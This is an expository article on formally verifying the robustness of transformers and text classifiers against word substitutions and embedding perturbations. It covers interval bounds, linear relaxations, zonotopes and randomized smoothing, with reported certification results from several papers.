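# Robustness verification of transformers and attempts to verify language models

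## What does it mean to verify a language model?

Robustness verification means proving mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only some of those inputs. It grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs. Researchers worked first on small control networks and image classifiers, had moved on to text classifiers by 2019, and began verifying transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, in 2020. The transformers they have verified so far are small, and most are classifiers rather than chatbots.

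Verifying a language model here means proving that it is robust, so that small changes to an input don't change its answer. Robustness is a weaker property than correctness, but it can be defined mathematically. Nobody can prove that a network recognises positive film reviews correctly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a positive review. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats in *Verification of Neural Networks*, and adds that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network.

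### One sentence and its rewordings

A sentiment classifier is a network that labels a review positive or negative. Albarghouthi (2021) says in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that if such a network labels "This movie is delightful" as positive, it should also label "This movie is enjoyable" as positive. A tester can try that swap and a few others, but each successful trial shows only that the network labels one sentence correctly.

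Replacing one word with a near-synonym can cause errors. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a normally trained classifier that labelled a review negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". Replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the label to positive.

A tester could try every combination of substitutions in a four-word sentence, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large as the text gets longer. Ten words with eight substitutes each give 9¹⁰ versions, about 3.5 billion, since each word may also stay as it is. In the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median review had 10³¹ permitted versions and the largest count was 10²⁷¹. If a search program finds no error, there may still be one among the versions it didn't try. A proof has to cover all the versions without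 running the network on each.

### The problem in symbols

Let $x_0$ be an input whose correct class is $y$, and let $f_j(x)$ be the score that the network gives to class $j$. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

Write $S$ for the perturbation set, the set of altered inputs for which the proof must hold. To verify robustness at $x_0$ is to show that

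$$\min_{x \in S} m(x) > 0.$$

If the smallest margin is positive, the model predicts the correct class everywhere in $S$, and a proof of this is a certificate. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification method for transformers and posed the problem this way for two classes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the same condition for any number of classes.

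Finding the minimum is hard even for networks much simpler than transformers. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If we knew which of these two cases applied to each ReLU, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear programming would find the minimum. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The algorithm considered a ReLU's two cases separately only when necessary, and in practice it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

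They also proved that no method can always avoid the explosion, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Their proof turns a famous hard problem into a question about a network. In the problem called 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false statements, and must decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one statement true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause:

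$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Add up the outputs for $n$ clauses, and the total can reach $n$ only if some assignment satisfies them all. So anyone who could always decide quickly whether a ReLU network's output can reach a given value could also solve 3-SAT quickly. (Some further ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.)

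*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. It also shows that the naive method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, under a standard conjecture about the hardness of satisfiability problems. This method enumerates every region of the input space on which the network is linear, which takes roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps for $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer. A particular trained network may be far easier to verify than these worst-case results suggest, but no fast verifier can guarantee a good answer on every network.

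### How to read a result

Verifiers for transformers mostly compute a guaranteed lower bound $L$ on the smallest margin instead of its exact value. If $L > 0$, the smallest margin is also positive, and the input is certified.

Suppose the smallest margin over $S$ is 0.4. A verifier that returns the lower bound $L = 0.1$ proves robustness, but a cruder one that returns $L = -0.2$ does not, even though the model is the same. Both verifiers are sound, meaning they never certify an input that is not robust, but incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a robust input.

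"Not certified" in a table of results means that the method found no proof of robustness. The model may still be robust, and showing that it is fragile requires a counterexample, an actual member of $S$ that the model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues call a violation that appears only in the verifier's approximation a "false alarm". Complete methods such as Reluplex end with either a proof or a counterexample, but may need exponential time.

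Even sound proofs usually treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Albarghouthi points to research showing that a network proved robust in real arithmetic may not be robust once one takes the individual bits into account.

### Which changes count

A certificate is only as interesting as its perturbation set, and work on text mostly uses two kinds.

One way to define $S$ is to list the allowed substitutes for each word. If $W_i$ is the list for position $i$, including the original word, then $S$ contains every sentence that takes one word from each list. Jia and colleagues built their lists from up to eight near neighbours of each word, in a space of word vectors designed to keep antonyms far apart. At test time they also dropped substitutes that made the text too improbable under a separate language model. The resulting claim, that no combination of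 the listed words changes the label, is easy to understand.

The other is a ball around embeddings. An embedding is the vector of numbers by which a model represents a word or token. Shi and colleagues choose a set $P$ of positions and let each embedding there move by at most $\epsilon$, while the rest of the sentence stays put:

$$\|x_i - x_i^0\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } i \in P, \qquad x_i = x_i^0 \ \text{ for } i \notin P.$$

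Here $x_i^0$ is the original embedding and $p$ determines how distance is measured. For $p = 2$ it is straight-line distance, for $p = \infty$ the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and for $p = 1$ the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates.

A ball is convenient for comparing verifiers because it needs no dictionary, but its meaning for language is less clear. Almost all of the infinitely many vectors inside it correspond to no word, and it may exclude a good synonym or include an antonym. A certificate for the ball covers a substitution list only if the ball contains the embeddings of all the listed words. Neither the ball nor the list, as defined here, covers inserted words, deleted words or free paraphrase. Albarghouthi holds that specification, choosing the right property to prove, is harder than verification itself, which seems right for text.

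When word lists define the allowed perturbations, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies against every allowed perturbation. This is a lower bound on the share that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, because the verifier may fail to certify some robust inputs. Accuracy against an attack gives an upper bound, because the attack may not find every perturbation that causes an error.

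Jia and colleagues report both limits on robustness for 1,000 film reviews: accuracy under attack, which is the upper limit, and certified accuracy, which is the lower. Their best classifier, trained specifically to make certification succeed, scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified, so its true robustness is known to within one percentage point. A network of the same type, trained instead with random rewordings added to the data, scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified. Its true robustness could be anywhere between those two figures, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.3% as a measurement of it.

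For balls, the usual score is the certified radius, the largest distance from an input's embeddings within which the method can prove that the answer does not change. A verifier searches for it by raising $\epsilon$ when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails. Shi and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.483 in straight-line distance for a one-layer transformer on Yelp reviews, with one word allowed to vary. They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label, which was 1.005 away on average. The smallest distance at which the answer can change is therefore, on average, between these two values.

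### Three ways to enclose a set of values

A verifier computes $L$ by passing an enclosure of the whole perturbation set through the network instead of a single input. After each operation, the new enclosure must contain every value the network could actually produce. If every step meets this requirement, the final enclosure contains every possible output and gives a safe lower bound on the margin. The enclosure may also contain impossible values, which make the verifier incomplete.

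The enclosure that takes the least computation is an interval, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each number. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these limits from layer to layer. An example from Albarghouthi shows the weakness of intervals. If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, then $x - x$ is always 0. But the interval for $-x$ is $[-1,0]$, and adding it to $[0,1]$ gives $[-1,1]$, because the intervals do not record that both terms come from the same $x$.

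Linear bounds fix this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on each number in the network, both written as linear functions of the input. In the example, both bounds on $x$ are $x$ itself, so the two terms cancel and the result is 0.

A zonotope gives the same answer by a different method. It represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables. Each noise variable lies between −1 and 1, and different quantities can share the same ones. If $x = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$, then $-x = -0.5 - 0.5e_1$, and the sum is again 0.

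The same cancellation can decide whether a proof succeeds. Another of Albarghouthi's examples has two classes, with the score $4 + e_1 + e_2$ for the correct one and $2 + e_1$ for the other. As intervals, the scores are $[2,6]$ and $[1,3]$, so the lower bound on the margin is $2 - 3 = -1$ and the proof fails. Subtracting the zonotopes cancels $e_1$ and leaves $2 + e_2$, which is at least 1, so the proof succeeds for the same network.

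Linear bounds and zonotopes are exact for addition and for multiplication by constants, but they lose precision at nonlinear operations, where the verifier has to fit straight edges around a curve or a kink. For a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges over $[-1,1]$, the lowest straight line that stays above the function is $(z+1)/2$. At $z = 0$, this line gives 0.5, while the ReLU outputs 0. Enclosing a nonlinear operation between two linear functions is called linear relaxation. A zonotope covers the gap by adding a new noise variable $e_2$, so for $z = e_1$ the output becomes $0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2$. These gaps can build up from layer to layer.

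### What a transformer adds

A transformer starts from a matrix $X$ with one row for each token, the token's embedding. Each layer multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to produce queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and combines them by self-attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^T$ compares the query at each position with the key at every position, and $\sqrt{d_k}$ is a fixed scaling factor. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The output at each position is the average of all the values under these weights.

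The layer adds its input to this result and applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the numbers at each position and divides by their standard deviation. A small feed-forward network follows, with the same addition and normalisation. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from their models because this made the bounds tighter with little loss of accuracy. Their certificates therefore apply to a slightly simplified transformer.

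An encoder, such as Google's BERT, reads a whole text at once and, with a final classification step, returns a label. A decoder, the type of model used in chatbots, generates text one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues verify encoder classifiers, where the margin has an obvious meaning. In a decoder, the same margin could show whether the next token stays the same, but a reply consists of many tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next.

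Even for encoders, attention creates problems that feed-forward and convolutional networks do not have. Those networks multiply uncertain inputs by weights that are fixed after training, then apply a function such as the ReLU to each number separately. In attention, the queries and keys both depend on the input, so the verifier must bound a product of two uncertain quantities. If one lies in $[-1,1]$ and the other in $[-3,-2]$, their product can be anything in $[-3,3]$, and how much each factor can change the product depends on the bounds on the other. The attention weights and the values they multiply are also both uncertain, and the softmax divides one uncertain number by a sum of uncertain numbers. Shi and colleagues call these interactions between uncertain quantities cross-nonlinearity.

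They call the other problem cross-position dependency. A convolution mixes each word with a few neighbours, and a recurrent network combines the current word with a summary of the earlier ones. In an encoder's attention layer, changing one word changes its key and value, which every position in the sentence uses. After one layer, the verifier must account for uncertainty at every position, including those where the perturbation set allowed no change.

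## How can a text classifier be certified against every word substitution?

Researchers first certified text classifiers in 2019, a year before anyone verified a transformer. They used intervals, the crudest of the three enclosures. Jia and colleagues enclose all 10³¹ permitted versions of a typical review in one region of embedding space and bound the classifier's score over that region, instead of running the classifier on each version.

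### From word lists to boxes

Jia and colleagues draw up each word's list of substitutes from the original review. Replacing one word therefore never changes the options for another, and the verifier can enclose each position separately. Let $\phi(w)$ be the vector for word $w$. The smallest box around the list $W_i$ for position $i$ has these limits in each coordinate $j$:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in W_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in W_i} \phi(w)_j.$$

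Take the two-word review "great film", with invented vectors $(a, b)$. "Great" is (2,1) and may become "fine", (1,0). "Film" is (0,1) and may become "movie", (0,0). The classifier averages $2a - b$ over the two words and adds a constant, the bias. A positive total means a positive review. Before the bias, the four versions score as follows:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| great film | 1 |
| great movie | 1.5 |
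| fine film | 0.5 |
| fine movie | 1 |

The true minimum is 0.5 plus the bias. But the box for the first word runs from 1 to 2 in $a$ and from 0 to 1 in $b$, so $2a - b$ can be as low as 1, at the corner (1,1). No word has that vector, which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great". The lowest value for the second word is −1, at "film" itself, so the interval bound on the average is 0 plus the bias. With a bias of 0.25, the bound is positive and the proof succeeds. With a bias of −0.25, the proof fails even though the classifier is robust, since every real version scores at least 0.25.

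The bound improves if the verifier computes $2a - b$ for each word before it takes limits. "Great" and "fine" then give 3 and 2, "film" and "movie" give −1 and 0, and the lowest average is exactly 0.5. Jia and colleagues similarly pass each word vector through a small learned layer before drawing the box, so that training can rearrange the words to fit boxes better. Without this layer, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

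### Interval rules

IBP then needs a rule for every operation in the network. For a linear layer, the midpoint of the output interval is the layer's output at the midpoints of the inputs. The output interval's half-width is the sum of the inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both limits. For a product of two uncertain numbers, the verifier multiplies the limits in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. A dot product, which attention uses to compare words, is a sum of such products.

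Softmax gives item $c$ its largest weight when the score of $c$ is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible:

$$u = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The lower limit on a weight combines its own lowest score with the highest scores of the others. If two scores both lie between 0 and 1, the upper limit on each weight is about 0.73. Each limit is correct by itself, but the intervals allow both weights to be 0.73 at once, even though the two must add up to 1.

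### Training for provability

On an ordinary network these bounds prove almost nothing, so Jia and colleagues put the bound into the training objective. The intervals for the class scores give an upper limit on the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, over all permitted versions of a review. The network then learns to minimise a mixture:

$$(1-\kappa)\,\text{(ordinary loss)} + \kappa\,\text{(upper limit on the worst-case loss)}.$$

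The limit comes from simple arithmetic, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss. Training starts with boxes of zero size and enlarges them. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points.

For their convolutional network on film reviews from the website IMDB, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
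| Random rewordings added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Robust training with IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The robust network's guaranteed minimum accuracy, 74.2%, is more than twice the highest score possible for the network trained on random rewordings, so loose bounds can't explain the advantage of robust training. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The robust network reached only 86% on its training data, and making it wider or deeper didn't help. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over 3 hours.

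They also certified a small attention model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 72.4% certified accuracy with word substitutions allowed in one of the two sentences. Interval bounds can therefore work for attention in a shallow network trained for certification.

### Typos, and a limit on the number of swaps

The box lets every word change at once, so it is too loose when only a few may change. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed at most $\delta$ swaps per text, each replacing a word with a synonym from a paraphrase database or a character with one next to it on an American keyboard. Suppose ten words can each lower the score by 1. With $\delta = 3$, the score can fall by at most 3, but a box around all the permitted texts allows a drop of 10.

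Huang and colleagues used a simplex instead, a solid whose corners are the original text $x_0$ and one point for each possible single swap. If $p_m$ is the text after swap $m$, the corner for that swap is

$$x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0).$$

For $\delta = 2$, each single swap gives a corner twice as far from the original text as the real swap. A text with two swaps lies halfway between two such corners, so the simplex contains it. In the example with ten words and three swaps, the simplex gives the correct drop of 3. But it also allows one word to move $\delta$ times as far as a real swap would move it. For "great film" with two swaps, doubling the move from "great" to "fine" takes the score from 1 to 0, so the bound is no better than the box's. The simplex helps most when the text is long and the swaps are few.

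They tested shallow convolutional networks, and with so few swaps they could also check every permitted text by brute force. These are the results for sentences from film reviews with up to three typos:

| Training | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when every variant is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
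| Typos found by an attack added | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The third row is the best evidence in this literature that testing only with attacks can overstate robustness. A network trained against the attack looked as robust as the IBP network, but brute force found errors for about two thirds of the sentences on which the attack had failed. For example, the attack failed on "you've seen them a million times", although changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the prediction.

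The gap was much smaller for synonym substitutions. When every variant was checked, the model trained against the attack had 74.6% accuracy and the model trained with IBP had 76.5%. No sentence had more than 5,136 synonym variants, compared with as many as 1,436,026 for typos. Verification seems to matter most when there are far too many variants for an attack to explore. IBP needs only two passes through the network per text, however many substitutions are allowed.

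### Smoothing: certifying a vote

Huang and colleagues expected interval bounds to loosen as networks gained layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applied interval bound propagation (IBP) to BERT, and the intervals became too wide to give a usable result. This gave randomized smoothing an advantage, because it needs only a model's outputs and so works on a network of any depth.

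*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted smoothing to word substitutions. It makes many random copies of a text, replacing each word with one drawn from a set of related words. BERT classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The certificate applies to this vote, so BERT on its own may still be fragile.

Changing a word to a synonym changes the set from which the method draws replacements, but the old and new sets overlap. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its set that word $i$ has in common with any of its synonyms. If an attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

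$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

The winner can lose at most $q$ and the runner-up can gain at most $q$, so the vote is robust if the winner leads by more than $2q$. If five words each have an overlap of 98%, the required lead is about 19 percentage points. With fifty such words it would be about 127 points, which is impossible.

Long reviews are certifiable only because many words have an overlap of 100%. Ye and colleagues group words that are linked by chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 words, each word gets the whole group as its replacement set. Swapping words within such a group can't affect the vote, because the smoothed classifier doesn't distinguish them. For larger groups, they use only the nearest words. Jia and colleagues had considered giving each chain of neighbours a single vector, but rejected the idea because one chain in their lists joined 19,122 of 50,000 words,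 including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The size of the replacement sets therefore strongly affects accuracy. If the sets are too small, they add too little noise and the vote is easy to shift. If they are too large, the noise destroys information the classifier needs. For a convolutional network on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.47% ordinary accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy. Sets of up to 100 gave 88.09% and 81.16%, and sets of up to 1,000 gave 67.54% and 65.13%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the method's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as the noise increased.

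The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can compute the exact vote over all random copies, so the method estimates it from a sample. Zhao and colleagues drew 30,000 samples per text and required 99.9% confidence in each certificate. Each certificate can still be wrong with up to 0.1% probability, so smoothing isn't sound in the strict sense that IBP is.

Certified accuracies from different papers are hardly comparable unless the perturbation sets match. Ye and colleagues used smoothing to certify BERT on 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Zhao and colleagues got 69.20% with the same method and the larger substitution lists of Jia and colleagues. The convolutional network with IBP scored 74.2% in the original experiments, 79.74% with the lists of Ye and colleagues, and 68.60% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, who dropped the language-model filter on substitutes.

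Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called CISS. A shallow network turns the text into a vector, and IBP bounds the distance $\hat R$ that any permitted substitutions can move it. The method then adds Gaussian noise to the vector and passes the result on to BERT, again taking a vote. If the winning label gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, no shift shorter than

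$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.975$, the safe distance is 1.96. The text is certified if $\hat R$ is no greater than $R$. This raised certified accuracy on IMDB to 76.45%, because the intervals had to pass through only a few layers and the noise no longer depended on groups of synonyms.

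### Edits that change the length

None of these certificates covers a repeated or missing word. Such an edit shifts every later word, which changes the model's input at each of those words because a transformer adds a position vector to each word vector. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, introduced ARC-Tran, which handles these edits by keeping word and position vectors separate until it has determined where an edit has moved each word.

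Their main idea was to compute attention one token at a time. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of token $i$ and $v_i$ its value. The average $f_i$ over the first $i$ tokens follows from the previous average, and $g_i$ keeps track of the total weight so far:

$$f_i = f_{i-1} + \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})(v_i - f_{i-1}), \qquad g_i = \log\!\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\right),$$

starting from $f_1 = v_1$ and $g_1 = s_1$. In this formula $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each step depends only on the one before. The verifier can therefore merge all edited beginnings of a sentence that have used up the same edits, instead of storing every earlier token for each of them.

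The ARC-Tran experiment used a decoder with one layer and two attention heads on short film-review sentences, allowing up to two duplicated words and two synonym swaps. ARC-Tran certified 64.80% of the test sentences, while a brute-force check found that 72.71% were robust, so about 8% of the sentences were robust but not certified. Accuracy on unmodified sentences was 79.19%, almost the same as with normal training. The model had no layer normalisation, and the experiment didn't include deletions, although the method can express them.

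### Do the certified sentences keep their meaning?

A substitution list can include words that aren't interchangeable. For example, "fine" is fainter praise than "great", so a model that predicts star ratings arguably should rate them differently. If a substitution changes the correct answer, a certificate for the whole list proves that the model gets some versions wrong, because it guarantees the same prediction for all of them.

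A region of embedding space may also fail to match the sentences it is meant to cover. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They studied small classifiers that recognise medical questions, or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model turned each sentence into a single vector, and the verifier checked only the classifier that took this vector as input. Proofs succeeded for up to 99.60% of tiny cubes around the training sentences, but such a cube may contain no sentence except the one at its centre. When the cubes were ten times as wide, proofs succeeded for at most about 5% of them.

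Casadio and colleagues got a better compromise by generating rewordings of each sentence and drawing a box around their vectors, rotating the box to fit closely. These boxes contained up to 47.67% of a fresh set of rewordings. On a classifier without robust training, a complete verifier could certify up to 66.83% of the boxes. Both sets of rewordings came from the same kinds of automatic edits, so the boxes may well cover less of what people actually type.

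Automatic rewordings don't always keep the original meaning either. Two annotators compared 290 altered sentences with their originals. One judged that about 88% kept the original label and the other about 85%, but they often disagreed about which ones. One original asked whether having emotions would make "you" a computer or a human, and its rewording asked the same about computers in general. Both annotators thought the two were close in meaning, but the rewording no longer asked whether the user was talking to a machine. Casadio and colleagues found reworded sentences from the wrong class in at most 0.09% of the boxes, but their search could find only errors among the sentences they had generated.

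Casadio and colleagues recommend building regions from rewordings, discarding rewordings whose vectors lie far from the original's, and training the classifier against worst-case points in those regions. They also recommend that papers report how many unseen rewordings the regions contain and how many regions contain sentences from the wrong class. With this procedure, the verified regions contained 70.6% of the medical rewordings but only 21.65% of those about talking to a machine. They propose putting such a classifier in front of a large language model to divert sensitive questions to a system with fixed rules. The proof would guarantee that the classifier flags any question whose vector falls inside a verified region. Flagging questions outside those regions would depend on the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

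## How are guaranteed bounds carried through self-attention?

Shi and colleagues carried linear bounds, rather than intervals, through the transformer to keep track of how quantities vary together. Later papers call their method CROWN-BaF. CROWN is a 2018 verifier for feed-forward networks that works backward from the output, and BaF stands for the mix of backward and forward steps that Shi and colleagues used for attention.

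### Two planes around a product

Attention compares words by multiplying queries with keys. Suppose one coordinate $q$ of a query lies between 1 and 3, and the matching coordinate $k$ of a key lies between −1 and 2. Then $q-1$, $k+1$ and $2-k$ are never negative, so

$$(q-1)(k+1) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (q-1)(2-k) \ge 0.$$

Multiplying out gives a lower and an upper bound on the product:

$$-q+k+1 \;\le\; qk \;\le\; 2q+k-2.$$

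Each bound is a plane over the rectangle of possible pairs $(q,k)$. The upper plane is exact along the edges $q=1$ and $k=2$, and loosest at the opposite corner, $(3,-1)$, where it gives 3 but the true product is −3.

The planes are still much better than intervals, because $q$ and $k$ both depend on the input. For example, suppose $q = 2+t$ and $k = 0.5-1.5t$, where the input $t$ is a number between −1 and 1. Intervals allow the product to reach $3 \times 2 = 6$, although $q=3$ and $k=2$ never occur together. Substituting these formulas into the upper plane gives $2.5+0.5t$, which is at most 3. The true maximum is about 2.04.

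An attention score is a sum of such products, so the verifier adds their bounding planes to get an upper and a lower bound on each score, both linear in the perturbed embeddings.

### From scores to attention weights

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into simpler operations. They exponentiate each score, take the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials, and multiply each exponential by that reciprocal. The exponential curves upward, so a straight line between its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it.

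The tangent has to stay positive over the whole range, because the verifier can't put an upper limit on the reciprocal of a number that might be 0. A tangent at $d$ crosses zero at $d-1$, so $d$ must be less than one unit above the lowest possible score. This makes the lower bound loose when the range is wide. For a score between 0 and 4, the permitted tangent reaches only about 10.8 at 4, where the exponential is 54.6.

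The verifier uses the two planes again to bound the product of the exponential and the reciprocal, and then to bound the product of the attention weights and the values. The bounds get looser with each step.

### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

At the end the verifier has a lower bound on the margin of the form $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the perturbed embedding. Over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, the smallest value of this function is

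$$w \cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon\,\|w\|_{p'}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1{p'} = 1.$$

For straight-line distance, $\|w\|_{p'}$ is just the length of $w$.

There are two ways to find $w$. A backward pass starts from the number to be bounded and repeatedly replaces each quantity with a linear bound in terms of the layer before, until only the input remains. Positive and negative weights can cancel during these replacements. A forward pass starts from the input and writes each layer's numbers as linear functions of the embeddings. It takes less computation, but it requires fixing an upper and a lower bound at every layer, so there is less cancellation.

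Backward passes through attention require a lot of computation because every position depends on every other. With $m$ operations and $n$ words, the verifier needs on the order of $m^2n^2$ coefficient matrices. Shi and colleagues used forward bounds inside the attention layers and backward bounds everywhere else. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it substitutes that layer's stored forward bounds and goes directly to the input. If few words are perturbed, this reduces the number of matrices by a factor of $n$, to about $m^2n$.

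They compared the three options on reduced models, since the fully backward version was too expensive for the full-sized ones. On Yelp reviews, with one word perturbed in straight-line distance, they found:

| Method | Average certified radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fully forward | 0.599 | 12.4 |
| Fully backward | 0.947 | 140.4 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 |

### How tight the first bounds were

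The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch. Each average covers ten correctly classified test sentences. These sentences had at most 32 words when one word was perturbed and at most 16 when two were. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they judged it too hard to verify tightly.

For one perturbed word on Yelp, in straight-line distance, the averages were:

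| Layers | IBP radius | CROWN-BaF radius | Distance to nearest word that flips the label | CROWN-BaF radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

With intervals, each extra layer made the radius hundreds of times smaller. Linear bounds also became looser with each layer, though far more slowly. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews, the corresponding shares were 69%, 50% and 29%.

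The 7% figure depends on both the looseness of the proof and the sparsity of words in embedding space, so it doesn't measure how much of the true robustness the proof finds. Some vector that corresponds to no word may flip the label much closer to the original than any real word does, so the true radius could be anywhere between 0.072 and 1.090. But the distance to the nearest label-flipping word hardly changed with depth while the certified radius fell almost sevenfold, which suggests that much of the fall came from the proofs becoming looser.

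The radii seem to carry information about the models. Shi and colleagues used them to rank words by importance, treating a small radius as a sign that the prediction depends heavily on that word. On Yelp, the most important words included "terrible", "great" and "perfect", and the least important were mostly full stops and words like "the".

All these results depend on the simplified layer normalisation. With the standard version, the one-layer Yelp model had an average certified radius of 0.019, and the nearest label-flipping word was 15.4 away, so the radius covered about 0.1% of that distance, down from 48%. Standard layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which contains squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is 0 whenever its input might be either positive or negative. The verifier then has to allow for division by a number close to 0. Removing the division lowered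 this model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so it's a reasonable change when training a new classifier, but it doesn't help anyone verifying an existing model that uses standard layer normalisation.

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) later ran CROWN-BaF on deeper models. For their narrowest SST models, the average radius, measured in straight-line distance, fell from 0.328 with three layers to 0.083 with six and 0.0037 with twelve.

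### DeepT: zonotopes for balls

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes instead of planes. Its verifier, DeepT, had to handle round balls, which an ordinary zonotope can't describe exactly. Each noise variable in an ordinary zonotope ranges over $[-1,1]$ independently, so it can describe a box exactly. But in 128 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are more than eleven times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

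DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds a second group of noise variables that are bounded jointly:

$$x = c + A\varphi + Be, \qquad \|\varphi\|_p \le 1, \quad e_j \in [-1,1].$$

The vector $\varphi$ describes the original perturbation, and $e$ can represent the errors that the verifier introduces later. If $\varphi$ lies in a disc of radius 1, the range of $3\varphi_1 + 4\varphi_2$ is $[-5,5]$. Treating the two variables as independent would give $[-7,7]$.

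A product of two zonotopes contains products of noise variables. In the earlier example with $q=2+t$ and $k=0.5-1.5t$,

$$qk = 1 - 2.5t - 1.5t^2.$$

A zonotope can keep the linear part and enclose the last term, which lies between −1.5 and 0, using a new noise variable $e_1$. This gives $0.25 - 2.5t + 0.75e_1$, which is at most 3.5. This bound is slightly looser than the plane's bound of 3 and much tighter than the interval's bound of 6.

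For the softmax, DeepT also relaxes functions such as the exponential and the reciprocal separately, according to Zhang, Shen and colleagues. With zonotopes, the lines above and below each curve must be parallel, because a single new noise variable must cover the gap between them. CROWN-BaF can give the two lines different slopes.

Every product and every nonlinear function can add noise variables, so an attention layer soon produces more than fit in memory. DeepT therefore reduces their number between layers. One sound way to do this is to replace several small noise terms in a quantity with one new term whose weight is the sum of their absolute weights. The quantity's range stays the same, but it no longer shares the replaced noise variables with other quantities, so those terms can't cancel when the quantities are combined.

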